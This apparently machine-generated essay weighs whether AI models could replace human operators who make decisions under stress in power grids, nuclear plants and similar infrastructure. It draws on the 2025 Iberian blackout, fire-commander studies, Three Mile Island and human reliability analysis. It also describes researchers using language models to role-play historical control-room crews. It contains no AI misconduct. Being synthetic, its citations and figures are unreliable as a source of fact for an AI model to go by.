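# Whether models can replace human judgement under stress in critical infrastructure

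## The question and the argument for replacement

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure quickly endangers life or stops a society working, such as power grids, nuclear plants, waterworks and air traffic control. Trained operators monitor and control these systems in real time, usually from a control room, and have to decide what to do when something goes wrong. Automatic equipment took over parts of that work decades ago, and companies and laboratories are now testing AI systems that forecast trouble and propose responses. A further step would be to let a model decide and act with no human ready to intervene.

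An emergency on the Spanish grid gives an idea of what replacing human judgement would involve. Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, power, voltage and frequency began to swing. The swings died away after five minutes, then returned at 12:19 for another three. Following a common protocol, controllers in Spain and France reduced the flow of power from Spain to France, switched more lines into service and changed the operating mode of the direct-current link between the two countries, and the swings stopped. These measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. At 12:32:57, protective equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada, and 27 seconds later the Iberian grid lost its last link to the rest of Europe. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for as long as 16 hours, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

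An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, carried out the official investigation. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists 49 members, including people from the Spanish and Portuguese grid companies and regulators, led by two people from Austria and Hungary, whose grids the blackout did not affect. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026 and left liability to the national authorities. The parties still disagree about who should have done what.

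### What operators do

On an ordinary day, a grid operator mostly keeps the grid within its limits. Automatic controls balance generation and demand second by second. The operator watches slower changes, switches lines in and out, connects or disconnects devices that raise and lower voltage, and adjusts transformers. Software tools help with this work. Contingency analysis, for example, calculates what would happen if a given line or power station failed. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives five or ten minutes as a typical interval between runs of such tools. Reactor crews and air traffic controllers watch different things, but they too spend long stretches monitoring and intervene now and then.

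In a crisis, operators first have to work out what is happening, often from readings that disagree or arrive late. Then they choose among actions that all have drawbacks, while talking to power stations and neighbouring control rooms. If the system still collapses, they have to restore it. In Spain that meant starting some power stations with no outside supply (a "black start"), growing islands of live grid around them, and bringing in power from France and Morocco. Several attempts to build islands failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those regions from their neighbours. Voice communications broke down at distribution companies and power stations. Portugal had its whole grid back at 00:22, and Spain had its transmission system back at about 04:00.

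Expert judgement is how an experienced person reads a situation and chooses what to do when no rule settles the matter. The protocol for damping the swings was a rule, but deciding how hard to press it while the voltage crept up was at least partly a matter of judgement. Stress is the strain of deciding under threat, time pressure, overload or uncertainty. Operators had plenty of cause for it that morning, when EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. Its reviewers warn that switching at such a rate can impair operators' grasp of the situation and outrun the software meant to support them.

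### Which decisions were too fast for people

Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power pulls the voltage down. Lightly loaded lines produce it and push the voltage up, so cutting exports and adding lines had the side effect of raising the voltage. Many Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power at midday. Each one that dropped off the grid left the voltage higher, which led protective equipment to disconnect more of them.

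According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation when the Granada transformer tripped, another 727 near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more across five provinces about a second later. By 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the first loss, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of the continent. No person could have done anything useful in that time. The control room may not have had much warning either, since the transformer's protection reacted to high voltage on its 220-kilovolt side, while Modern Power Systems reports that the 400-kilovolt side was at an unremarkable 417.9. Heavier spinning machinery adds inertia, which slows changes in frequency, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the two countries would have lost step "even with significantly higher inertia values".

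Only automatic equipment could act at that speed, and some of it made things worse. Protection settings at a number of plants were lower than the rules required, so the plants disconnected too early. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to save the grid, worked as designed but did not help. It was designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers frequency, and the problem here was high voltage. EPRI adds that shedding load can sometimes raise an overvoltage further. Machine speed was necessary in that half-minute, but someone also had to foresee this kind of failure and build the right response into the equipment.

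The minutes before the Granada trip are harder to classify. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power, and Spanish operators switch them by hand. At 12:32 they had about 58% of the reactor capacity connected. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier because voltages dipped during the swings, and they had no time to reconnect them once voltages began to climb. The panel recommended automatic switching. An alert operator might have been able to reconnect the reactors between 12:22, when the second bout of swings ended, and 12:32, but would have had little reason to hurry because the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts, the normal European ceiling.

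People had more time to act during the half hour of swings. The swings at 12:19 were of a type in which large regions of the European grid move against one another. EPRI's reviewers think that starting up generators with suitably tuned stabilisers generally damps such swings better than switching lines does. Gas plants start too slowly for this, but other grids often use hydroelectric plants. The reviewers could find no public explanation of why nobody in Spain brought hydroelectric plants online.

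Staff at Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, had hours to decide whether to replace a generating unit in Andalusia that became unavailable on the evening of 27 April. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, reports that the company had another unit fill in overnight, ran security assessments in the morning, and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. By EPRI's count, 28 April had the fewest scheduled voltage-controlling units of any day recorded in 2025. If that decision was a mistake, it was made during routine planning before the emergency began, so stress is not the obvious explanation.

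Whether it was a mistake is disputed. Red Eléctrica (2025) says that it planned as it did on any other day, assuming that generators would meet their voltage-control obligations, and that on 28 April they did not. The panel's findings partly support this, because several large conventional generators reached the required reactive output less than 75% of the time. After the final report appeared, the company said that it "did not fail", as reported in Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The Spanish government's earlier inquiry was more critical. *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) lists planning failures among the inquiry's findings. EPRI's criticisms should also be discounted somewhat, because Iberdrola and Endesa, two companies with power plants in Spain, paid for the review.

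The slowest decisions date back to months before the 2025 blackout. Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) describes calls in which technicians reported voltage trouble to Red Eléctrica's control centre as early as January 2025. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a Spanish Senate commission concluded the blackout came from a known vulnerability, though the opposition People's Party, which controls the Senate, had reasons to reach that conclusion. Regulators and grid companies could have changed the voltage rules, checked protection settings or automated the reactors at any time in those months.

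Protective equipment works in milliseconds to seconds, and operators work over minutes to hours. Machines took over the fast decisions long ago, so the case for replacing operators has to rest on the slower ones. No human could have kept up with the last 27 seconds, but that is a poor reason to conclude that a model should also have been in charge during the morning.

### Three things people call a model

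Replacement means giving a model the authority to decide and act, with no person expected to step in. Engineers and psychologists use "model" for at least three things relevant here, and people often cite evidence about one when arguing about another. The shunt reactors can illustrate all three.

One kind of model predicts operators' errors. Such models belong to human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely a person is to fail at a task in given conditions. A model might use the time available, the quality of the displays and the workload to estimate the probability that a crew fails to reconnect the reactors within ten minutes. Managers can use this estimate to decide where to add staff or automation. But the model cannot switch a reactor, and even if it predicted every failure correctly, it would not establish what the crew should have done.

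Copying the expert is a more ambitious approach. Builders use records of what experienced controllers did in many situations to fit a formula or train a network that produces the same action in the same situation. The resulting model can operate a system, but it also picks up the experts' habits, including bad ones. A model trained on Spanish control-room logs up to April 2025 would presumably have learned the measures that damped the swings but also raised the voltage.

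A task model starts from the operator's goals, such as keeping voltages within limits and customers supplied, and its builders care little whether it decides as a person would. They typically train it by trial and error in a simulator, where it may find better actions than any operator has tried. But it is only as good as the simulator, which the Spanish case makes a little worrying. If its builders had assumed, as Red Eléctrica did, that generators would follow the voltage rules, the model would have been trained on a grid that behaved differently from the real one.

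### Advice and authority at the end of 2026

In grids, power plants and offshore fields, most of the AI involved in operators' decisions gives advice. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grids of the United States and Canada, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in 2024, but it is now dated. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, describes software that gives operators "real-time insights and recommendations". ERCOT's newer work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Walton reported on in December in *Machine Learning Curves* (2026), uses machine learning to plan how new plants and customers connect to the grid. This planning is useful, but it is office work that nobody does in an emergency.

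The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). Funding this research is still far from giving AI the authority to open a circuit breaker. AZoM describes how the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the department's laboratories, is testing tools with Amazon Web Services in a control centre built for research. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of the physics, partly because language models make things up, and would help operators make decisions such as which lines to shut off during a wildfire.

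Todd Hay, a researcher on that project, says the grid needs automated tools because data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, too fast for humans to respond. He also says those tools should give the human what he or she needs to make an informed decision. Since nobody can make an informed decision in tens of milliseconds, the two points are consistent only if automation handles the fast swings alone and the operator keeps the slower choices, which is roughly how the work is divided today.

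Some AI systems have real authority to act, but only over narrow tasks. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* mentions grid operators who use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, and systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings or move electricity use to cheaper hours. When RAND's researchers modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe, the building controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. The researchers also ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators and found that overall performance began to decline as more operators acquired AI, because those without it could not make sense of the others' actions.

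Power plants look similar, at least as a supplier describes them. Mark Robens of Siemens Energy, which supplies plant control systems, told Larson (2026), in *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation*, that AI in plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operational data. The boldest-sounding case is Yggdrasil, an oil and gas development more than 150 kilometres off Norway, which Aker BP's operators will run from a control room in Stavanger. POWER Magazine's *No Boots on Deck?* presents it as a step towards autonomous operation but says that human operators must retain final authority.

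None of these projects lets a trained model run a control room alone in an emergency. Neither does GridOptions, a tool that proposes switching plans to Dutch grid operators, and legal duties of human oversight also discourage it. But if operators stop checking what the software proposes, it can end up making the decisions in practice. Auditors in New York who looked at utilities' use of AI cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

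### The four premises

The argument for replacing operators entirely requires the system to be at least as safe without them as with them. The model can sometimes fail, since operators do too. The argument has four premises and needs all of them, but someone who rejects one might still accept a model's authority over particular decisions.

1. *A model can capture or match expert judgement under stress.* Operators leave a rich trail of switching logs, measurements and recorded phone calls, and a model could learn from it. A task model would not even have to imitate them, so long as its results were as good. There is also a practical motive, since by POWER Magazine's account experienced operators in the energy industry are retiring faster than they can pass on what they know.

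2. *A model does not suffer stress, so it would be at least as reliable as a person in an emergency.* A program has no fear or fatigue. It can carry out a hundred switching actions in a morning without losing track of them, and it runs the same calculation during a cascade as on a quiet night.

3. *Backup automated systems can cover a model's failures as well as people cover one another's.* A backup automated system is a second machine or program that takes over, or votes, when the first fails. Engineers have long relied on redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform a function, and a spare copy of a program costs far less than a second shift of trained staff.

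4. *Replacement loses nothing else that safety needs.* If an operator's job consists of watching, deciding and switching, then a system that does all three equally well leaves no gap. Removing people removes their mistakes as well, and on an offshore platform it also takes them out of danger.

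## How experts judge under stress and when they fail

Premise 2 is that a model would be at least as reliable as a person in an emergency, because programs feel no fear or fatigue. Whether this is true depends on how well experienced people decide under pressure, and on how many of their failures come from stress rather than from causes that would also make a model fail. Some of the best field evidence comes from firefighters, who face emergencies often enough for psychologists to study them.

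### Deciding by recognition

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began interviewing fire commanders, the officers who direct crews at the scene, to find out how they decide when they have less than a minute. The commanders mostly did not compare options, although textbooks often describe a decision as listing the options, scoring each on everything that matters and choosing the one with the highest total. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) proposed a different account, the recognition-primed decision model. This model is a description of how people think, not a computer program.

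Fire commanders match cues, such as the colour of the smoke, the heat and the feel of the roof underfoot, to a pattern they have built up from earlier fires. The pattern gives them goals, expectations about what the fire will do next, and a usual response. They consider that response on its own. If they have time, they imagine carrying it out and look for where it might go wrong. If they find no problem, they give the order. Otherwise, they adjust the plan or drop it for the next most typical response. When the fire does something unexpected, they reassess the situation.

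One commander arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign, with two of his crew holding on to her. The standard equipment was a harness that fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to fit it, but rejected the idea because it would endanger her and the crew. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and he could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind, and he ordered one. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have been the easiest option. He had not thought of it because firefighters no longer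 saw rope as a main rescue tool.

The expectations matter as much as the response. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water did less than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit the usual pattern.

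The researchers interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult or unusual incidents. Each officer told the whole story, then went through it again with the interviewers against a timeline. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. At 127 of them, or 81%, the officer recognised the situation and acted on that recognition. Fewer than 12% of the points showed any sign of the officer comparing options side by side. Most of the decisions took less than a minute.

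These figures rest on what the officers remembered. The interviewers asked about deliberate comparison first and tried other explanations only when that failed, which makes the low figure for comparison more convincing. But the interviewers often had to work out the alternatives themselves, sometimes by suggesting what a foolish novice might have done, and they did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. The study is good evidence that experts decide by recognition. However, it was not about whether their decisions were correct, so it does not show how often experts are right, which matters more for a comparison with machines.

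One fire in the sample, at an oil pumping station, burned for about a week and was unlike any the local crews had dealt with. Several fire departments had trouble coordinating, nobody was clearly in command at first, and the officers eventually brought in consultants. Officers used recognition at only 10 of the 22 decision points there, compared with 117 of 134 in all the other incidents. They also had hours to think and usually decided in groups, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference suggests that experts can rely on recognition much less often when an emergency is new to them.

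### When intuition deserves trust

Another tradition in psychology, research on heuristics and biases, is much more skeptical of experts. Its researchers, among them Daniel Kahneman, study the mental shortcuts people use when they have no skilled answer. In 2009, Kahneman and Klein reviewed the evidence on both sides in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* and found, to their surprise, that they mostly agreed.

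The evidence for doubting expert judgement goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the professionals had. A later review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, found the formula more accurate in 63, the human judge more accurate in 8 and no difference in 65.

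Laboratory experiments show how intuition can go wrong. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 then give far higher estimates of the price than people asked the same question with $30,000. Kahneman and Klein expect a gap of about $35,000. People who have just been swayed this way confidently deny that the number influenced them.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a control room. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) question whether biases found in college students doing artificial tasks explain much about disasters. Meehl's forecasters were professionals, but they were predicting outcomes such as reoffending, for which the available clues are weak. The formulas were often wrong too, and did better than the professionals largely because they used weak clues consistently. Kahneman and Klein point out that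 the studies did not find clinicians missing strong ones.

Their joint conclusion is that skilled intuition needs two things:

- *A regular environment.* There have to be stable relationships between cues that someone could in principle identify and what happens next, or between those cues and the results of possible actions.
- *The chance to learn its regularities.* The person needs prolonged practice, with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

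Both conditions are necessary. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both, and some can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive. Experts who make long-term political forecasts have neither, and in a large study they did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Confidence does not distinguish the two groups. Kahneman and Klein call it "an unreliable indication of the validity of intuitive judgments and decisions". People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is weak.

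People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease.

### A routine fault and a rare emergency

Suppose lightning strikes a power line, protective equipment disconnects it, and the power shifts onto neighbouring lines. The physics is the same every time. The operator can soon see whether a switching action has relieved an overloaded line, and will deal with many similar faults over a career. This meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, so there is good reason to trust the operator's first judgement. A model would also have plenty of examples to learn from.

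The physics is as regular in a once-in-a-career emergency, such as the Iberian blackout, as in routine operation. But an operator may have had no chance to learn what such a collapse looks like from the control room. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar problem for firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding around the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. Instruments can also fail and readings can arrive late, which can make a regular physical system look irregular on the screens.

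A person may also be expert in one part of an emergency and not in another. An operator who is good at damping swings on a grid, for instance, may not be good at handling the high voltage that can follow. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

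Kahneman and Klein differ in emphasis on whether experts notice when a situation is outside their expertise. Klein stresses that good experts do, like the officer who got his crew out of the burning house. Kahneman is more struck by professionals who stay confident in tasks where they have no skill. Operators are probably closer to Klein's experts, because both researchers find that people with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error tend to know their limits, though operators get that feedback mostly from ordinary faults.

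Simulators partly solve the problem by letting a crew face the same rare accident a dozen times and find out at once whether its response worked. Virtual experience seems to help, since Kahneman and Klein credit fire commanders' skill partly to fires they had only imagined or talked about. But a simulator reproduces only the physics and failures its builders put in, and trainees arrive expecting trouble. Practising many accidents may better prepare a crew for a new one, or may lead the crew to mistake it for one it has practised.

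### What stress does

Acute stress makes the body release hormones including noradrenaline and cortisol, as *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function* describes, and makes people more anxious. Psychologists have mostly looked for its mental effects in three abilities: working memory, which holds information in mind while someone uses it; cognitive flexibility, which is switching between approaches to a problem or ways of seeing it; and inhibition, which is ignoring distractions and holding back habitual responses.

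Experimenters induce stress in fairly gentle ways. In *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions* (Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues, 2016), 20 healthy volunteers added up numbers against the clock while another 20 rested. The arithmetic raised heart rates and self-reported stress. Both groups then took tests of abilities such as attention, planning and monitoring. Starcke and colleagues ran the experiment because earlier results differed on the size and even the direction of stress's effects.

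Grant Shields and colleagues pooled many experiments on acute stress and found that it impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility. Stressed people were also worse at ignoring irrelevant information but better at holding back a habitual response. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected that the team had miscategorized some tests. One asks people to repeat a list in order, which Dang considers a test of working memory rather than inhibition. Shields (2017), in *Response*, answered that the categories followed earlier research. The dispute is mainly about inhibition, and the findings on memory and flexibility matter more for operators.

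Stress may also change how people search for options. According to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, a second pooled analysis, of decisions under uncertainty, found significant effects of stress only where chasing rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy. One hypothesis to explain this is that stressed people decide without considering all the options. That would matter less to a fire commander, who rarely considers more than one option anyway.

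Time pressure seems to harm deliberate analysis most. Klein and colleagues cite two experiments in which people who had learned analytic decision methods did better when they had enough time, but showed no sign of benefiting when they were rushed. In another set of experiments, people under time pressure became less able to apply their own decision rules.

This suggests that stress should hurt novices more than experts when the experts are in a familiar situation. A novice has to reason through each step, which takes working memory, while an expert recognizes the situation quickly and with little effort. This is an inference from how recognition works, and an experiment on volunteers doing mental arithmetic cannot confirm it. In an unfamiliar emergency, experts would lose much of that advantage because they would have to keep several conflicting readings in mind and be willing to abandon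 their first explanation, and stress impairs both abilities.

The fire study gives some idea of how moderate and extreme pressure differ. The researchers rated the urgency of each decision from the timeline. At 56 decision points, the incident had some potential to get worse, and commanders compared options at 12 of them, though 7 of those 12 came from the pumping station. At another 39, lives were under threat. Commanders compared options at none of these and relied on recognition at 37. The study doesn't establish whether the decisions also got worse.

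A naval disaster is better evidence that stress can ruin an expert crew's judgement. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the most technologically advanced ships in the US Navy, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. The Navy's investigators found that the ship's systems had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had probably made the crew misread the data. This is what we would expect if premise 2 is true. The Navy responded by starting a research programme on decision-making under stress.

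### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is harder to blame on stress. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve should have closed within seconds but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

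A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open, so it went out when the signal stopped, whether or not the valve had closed. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which should have been a clue that the valve was still open, but the operators were used to high readings there because of an earlier leak. Like the physician with the typhoid patients, they had learned a misleading lesson from experience.

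Another reading did more harm. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system that regulates its pressure. A full pressuriser normally means a full reactor, but the stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser, so the level there rose even as the reactor lost water. The operators' training had stressed the danger of letting the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They concluded that there was too much water and sharply cut the flow of water from the emergency pumps, which had started automatically.

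The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the crew had left the emergency pumps running. The crew had overridden a simple automatic system that had responded correctly.

Stress may have contributed. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing separated the important ones from the rest. But the crew had over two hours to correct its mistake, and more people arrived to help. Their error looks like mistaken recognition. They matched a full pressuriser to the pattern they knew best, then found separate explanations for the signs that did not fit, such as the falling pressure, the hot pipe and the shaking of the main coolant pumps. Psychologists call this fixation, a failure to revise one's reading of a situation as new evidence comes in. Woods and colleagues argue that the same factors produce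 both expertise and error, which fits this case well. They also warn that knowing the outcome biases judgements of what people did, and the right answer is easier to see now than it was for the crew at the time.

About two hours and twenty minutes into the accident, a supervisor who had come in for the next shift suspected that the relief valve was leaking. The crew closed a second valve in the same line, and the leak stopped. The supervisor probably found it easier to doubt the crew's explanation of the readings because he had not spent the night building it up. Even then, the crew did not realise how much water the reactor had lost and was slow to replace it, and about half of the core melted.

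The crew had also had little chance to learn that the pressuriser could fill up while the pressure in the reactor fell. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so little harm came of it. An engineer at the manufacturer saw the danger and wrote a warning, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. According to the commission, their simulator could not show the pressuriser filling while the pressure fell.

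### What freedom from stress is worth

Stress is a handicap that a program would escape, as premise 2 says. On the *Vincennes*, a program that only read the altitude data would have done better than the crew. Kahneman and Klein agree that algorithms can significantly outperform people in highly predictable settings, where people fail mainly through occasional lapses of attention. Much of an operator's routine monitoring is probably this predictable, and so is tracking a long series of switching actions.

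A model could still be less reliable than human operators in an emergency. At Three Mile Island, it would have received the same false indication that the valve had closed. If its builders had designed it to estimate the water in the reactor from the level in the pressuriser, as the plant's operators did, it could also have cut back the emergency pumps, even without being under stress. If they had trained it in the plant's own simulator, its training would not have included the combination of readings that misled the crew.

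A better program could have caught the error. The temperature and pressure of the cooling water together showed that it was boiling, which would not happen in a full, healthy reactor. A computer can make that comparison continuously. But someone first had to realise that the comparison was important, and before the accident the people who designed the control room and the training had not given it enough weight. Afterwards, regulators required plants to show operators how close the water was to boiling, which helps a human crew as much as it would help a model.

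Kahneman and Klein also set conditions for handing a judgement to an algorithm. Its builders need confidence that they have included the right variables, a reliable measure of success, and a body of similar cases. The situation must also be unlikely to change in a way that makes the algorithm obsolete. Routine grid faults come close to meeting all these conditions. A rare emergency usually lacks the similar cases, and it may involve a variable that nobody thought to include. Human experts have no pattern to recognise in such an emergency for much the same reasons, and removing stress does not supply the missing cases or variables.

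## Models of the expert: predicting errors and copying judgement

Premise 1 is that a model can capture or match expert judgement under stress. A model can match it by getting good results by any method, but capturing it requires a model of the expert. This is a formula, program or trained network that predicts or reproduces what an experienced person does. Safety analysts have built such models since the 1960s to estimate how often operators will fail, and psychologists and engineers have built others to do the expert's work.

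### Putting a number on human error

Human reliability analysis grew out of the risk assessments of the American nuclear programme. French, Bedford and colleagues (2011) write in *Human Reliability Analysis* that the early methods treated the operator as one more component of the plant. An analyst listed the tasks a crew had to complete after a fault, gave each a probability of failure, and combined the probabilities in a branching diagram.

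SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), from Idaho National Laboratory, is widely used today. Boring and Blackman, two researchers there, call its calculation especially straightforward. The analyst first classifies a task as a diagnosis (working out what is happening and how to respond) or an action (carrying out a step the crew already knows). A diagnosis starts with an error probability of 0.01 and an action with 0.001. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is above 1 for bad conditions and sometimes below 1 for good ones.

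Suppose a reactor crew has to work out that a relief valve is leaking. The analyst rates the stress as extreme (multiplier 5), the time as barely adequate (10) and the problem as highly complex (5), and leaves the other factors at 1. Multiplying everything gives

0.01 × 5 × 10 × 5 = 2.5

which cannot be a probability, since probabilities stop at 1. The method's manual, which dates from 2005, prescribes a correction whenever three or more factors are unfavourable. With *p* for the starting probability and *m* for the product of the multipliers, here 250, the corrected value is

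*p* × *m* / (*p* × (*m* − 1) + 1) = 2.5 / 3.49 ≈ 0.72

This amounts to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 250 gives 250 to 99, or 250 chances in 349.

So the crew would fail about seven times in ten, but this estimate depends heavily on the analyst's ratings. If a second analyst rates the stress as high rather than extreme (multiplier 2) and the time as normal (1), the estimated probability of failure falls to 0.1. SPAR-H's multipliers also have a fairly weak basis, since many come from the tables of an older method and the rest from expert judgement.

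The manual also has a multiplier of 50 for missing or misleading displays. At Three Mile Island, where the crew trusted a light that did not show whether the valve had closed, that multiplier alone would have raised the probability of a wrong diagnosis to 0.5. That estimate seems about right, but to apply the multiplier before the accident, an analyst would have had to realise that the light was misleading, and would then presumably have asked the plant to fix it.

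French and colleagues think human reliability analysis does the most good in this second use, finding weak points and improving the design. They are much more doubtful about using its numbers to license a plant. The methods suit simple tasks done in sequence, while many disasters involve higher-level decisions or responses to something nobody anticipated. The early methods also dealt better with people who fail to act than with people who do the wrong thing, as the Three Mile Island crew did when it cut back the emergency pumps. French and colleagues point out that no sensible manager would claim to predict what staff will do even 95% of the time, yet designers often need systems that fail less than once in ten million.

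Their review is now fifteen years old. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have since published a new method in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022). The method starts from a theory of how people process information, which is an improvement on treating them like mechanical components, but it still produces an error probability for a task the analyst has defined in advance.

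### Predictions against real crews

The most direct test of these methods was the International HRA Empirical Study, held at a nuclear control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated accidents, and teams of analysts who did not know the results used various methods to predict how the crews would do. NRC reports list nine crew actions after the rupture of a steam generator tube, which lets reactor water leak into the steam system, and four after a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. The NRC published its final report on the study in 2014.

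*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a later paper that draws on the final report, describes calculated failure probabilities that were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another. It puts the spread between calculated and experimental results at "close to three digits", which presumably means a factor of nearly a thousand. The methods also still required expert judgement, because they gave too little guidance and the quality of an analysis depended largely on the analyst's own knowledge and experience.

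Fourteen crews are also too few to check small failure probabilities. If all fourteen succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at the 95% confidence level. The study was therefore better suited to testing whether analysts had identified the hard tasks, and why they were hard, than to testing a predicted failure rate of one in a thousand.

No one has a trustworthy figure for how often a crew would fail in a rare emergency, so neither side of the argument about replacement can show whether a model would be safer. Accident statistics do not provide that figure. French and colleagues cite estimates that human error plays a part in over 90% of failures in the nuclear industry and over 70% of aviation accidents, but these percentages leave out the faults that people caught in time, so they cannot be turned into a failure rate.

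Another approach is to predict errors while the operator is working. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The researchers extracted measures from the plant's ordinary logs, such as how quickly someone reacted, how many alarms they silenced and how many procedures they opened. They used two statistical models to predict from these whether the person would bring the fault under control. Such a system could warn a supervisor that an operator is getting into difficulty, without an analyst having to guess the stress level beforehand. However, it learns the signs of trouble from faults staged in advance. One group also had an AI system that suggested what to do. It helped with the two easier faults but made little measurable difference in the third, which set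 off a flood of alarms.

### Simulated operators

Researchers can get around the shortage of data by having language models play operators as often as they like. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) used them in *TEAM-SimHRA* to recreate the control rooms at Three Mile Island and at Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986. They wanted to study failures that arise between people, such as a junior operator keeping quiet. Methods like SPAR-H handle these failures badly.

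In each simulation, the same language model played three members of the crew. Written instructions for each member described their knowledge, rank and usual behaviour under stress. At the start of a round, the program described the state of the plant, following the historical record. The three then spoke in order of rank, each having read everything said so far. A separate program scored the finished transcript on measures such as how long the crew took to find the right diagnosis and how often dissent was ignored.

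Xiao and colleagues counted a run as historically valid only if it met all their criteria. At Three Mile Island, for example, the diagnosis had to take between 100 and 170 minutes. Of 30 runs, 23 produced usable scores, and 10 of those (43.5%) passed. For Chernobyl, 10 of 19 usable runs (52.6%) passed. In the Three Mile Island runs that passed, the diagnosis took 134.8 minutes on average, close to the 138 minutes they report for the real crew.

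This is less impressive than it looks because a moderator, another program, read each round and sent the players hidden notes when they strayed from history. It corrected players who started to recover the plant too early, players who abandoned the historical misdiagnosis for a better one, and juniors who challenged their seniors. In trial runs without the moderator, players had strayed in these same ways. The simulated crew therefore found the answer late, and its juniors kept quiet, because the moderator steered them that way. Xiao and colleagues see the moderator as a stand-in for the social pressures of a real control room, but its corrections relied on knowing how the accident ended, which nobody in the real control room could have known.

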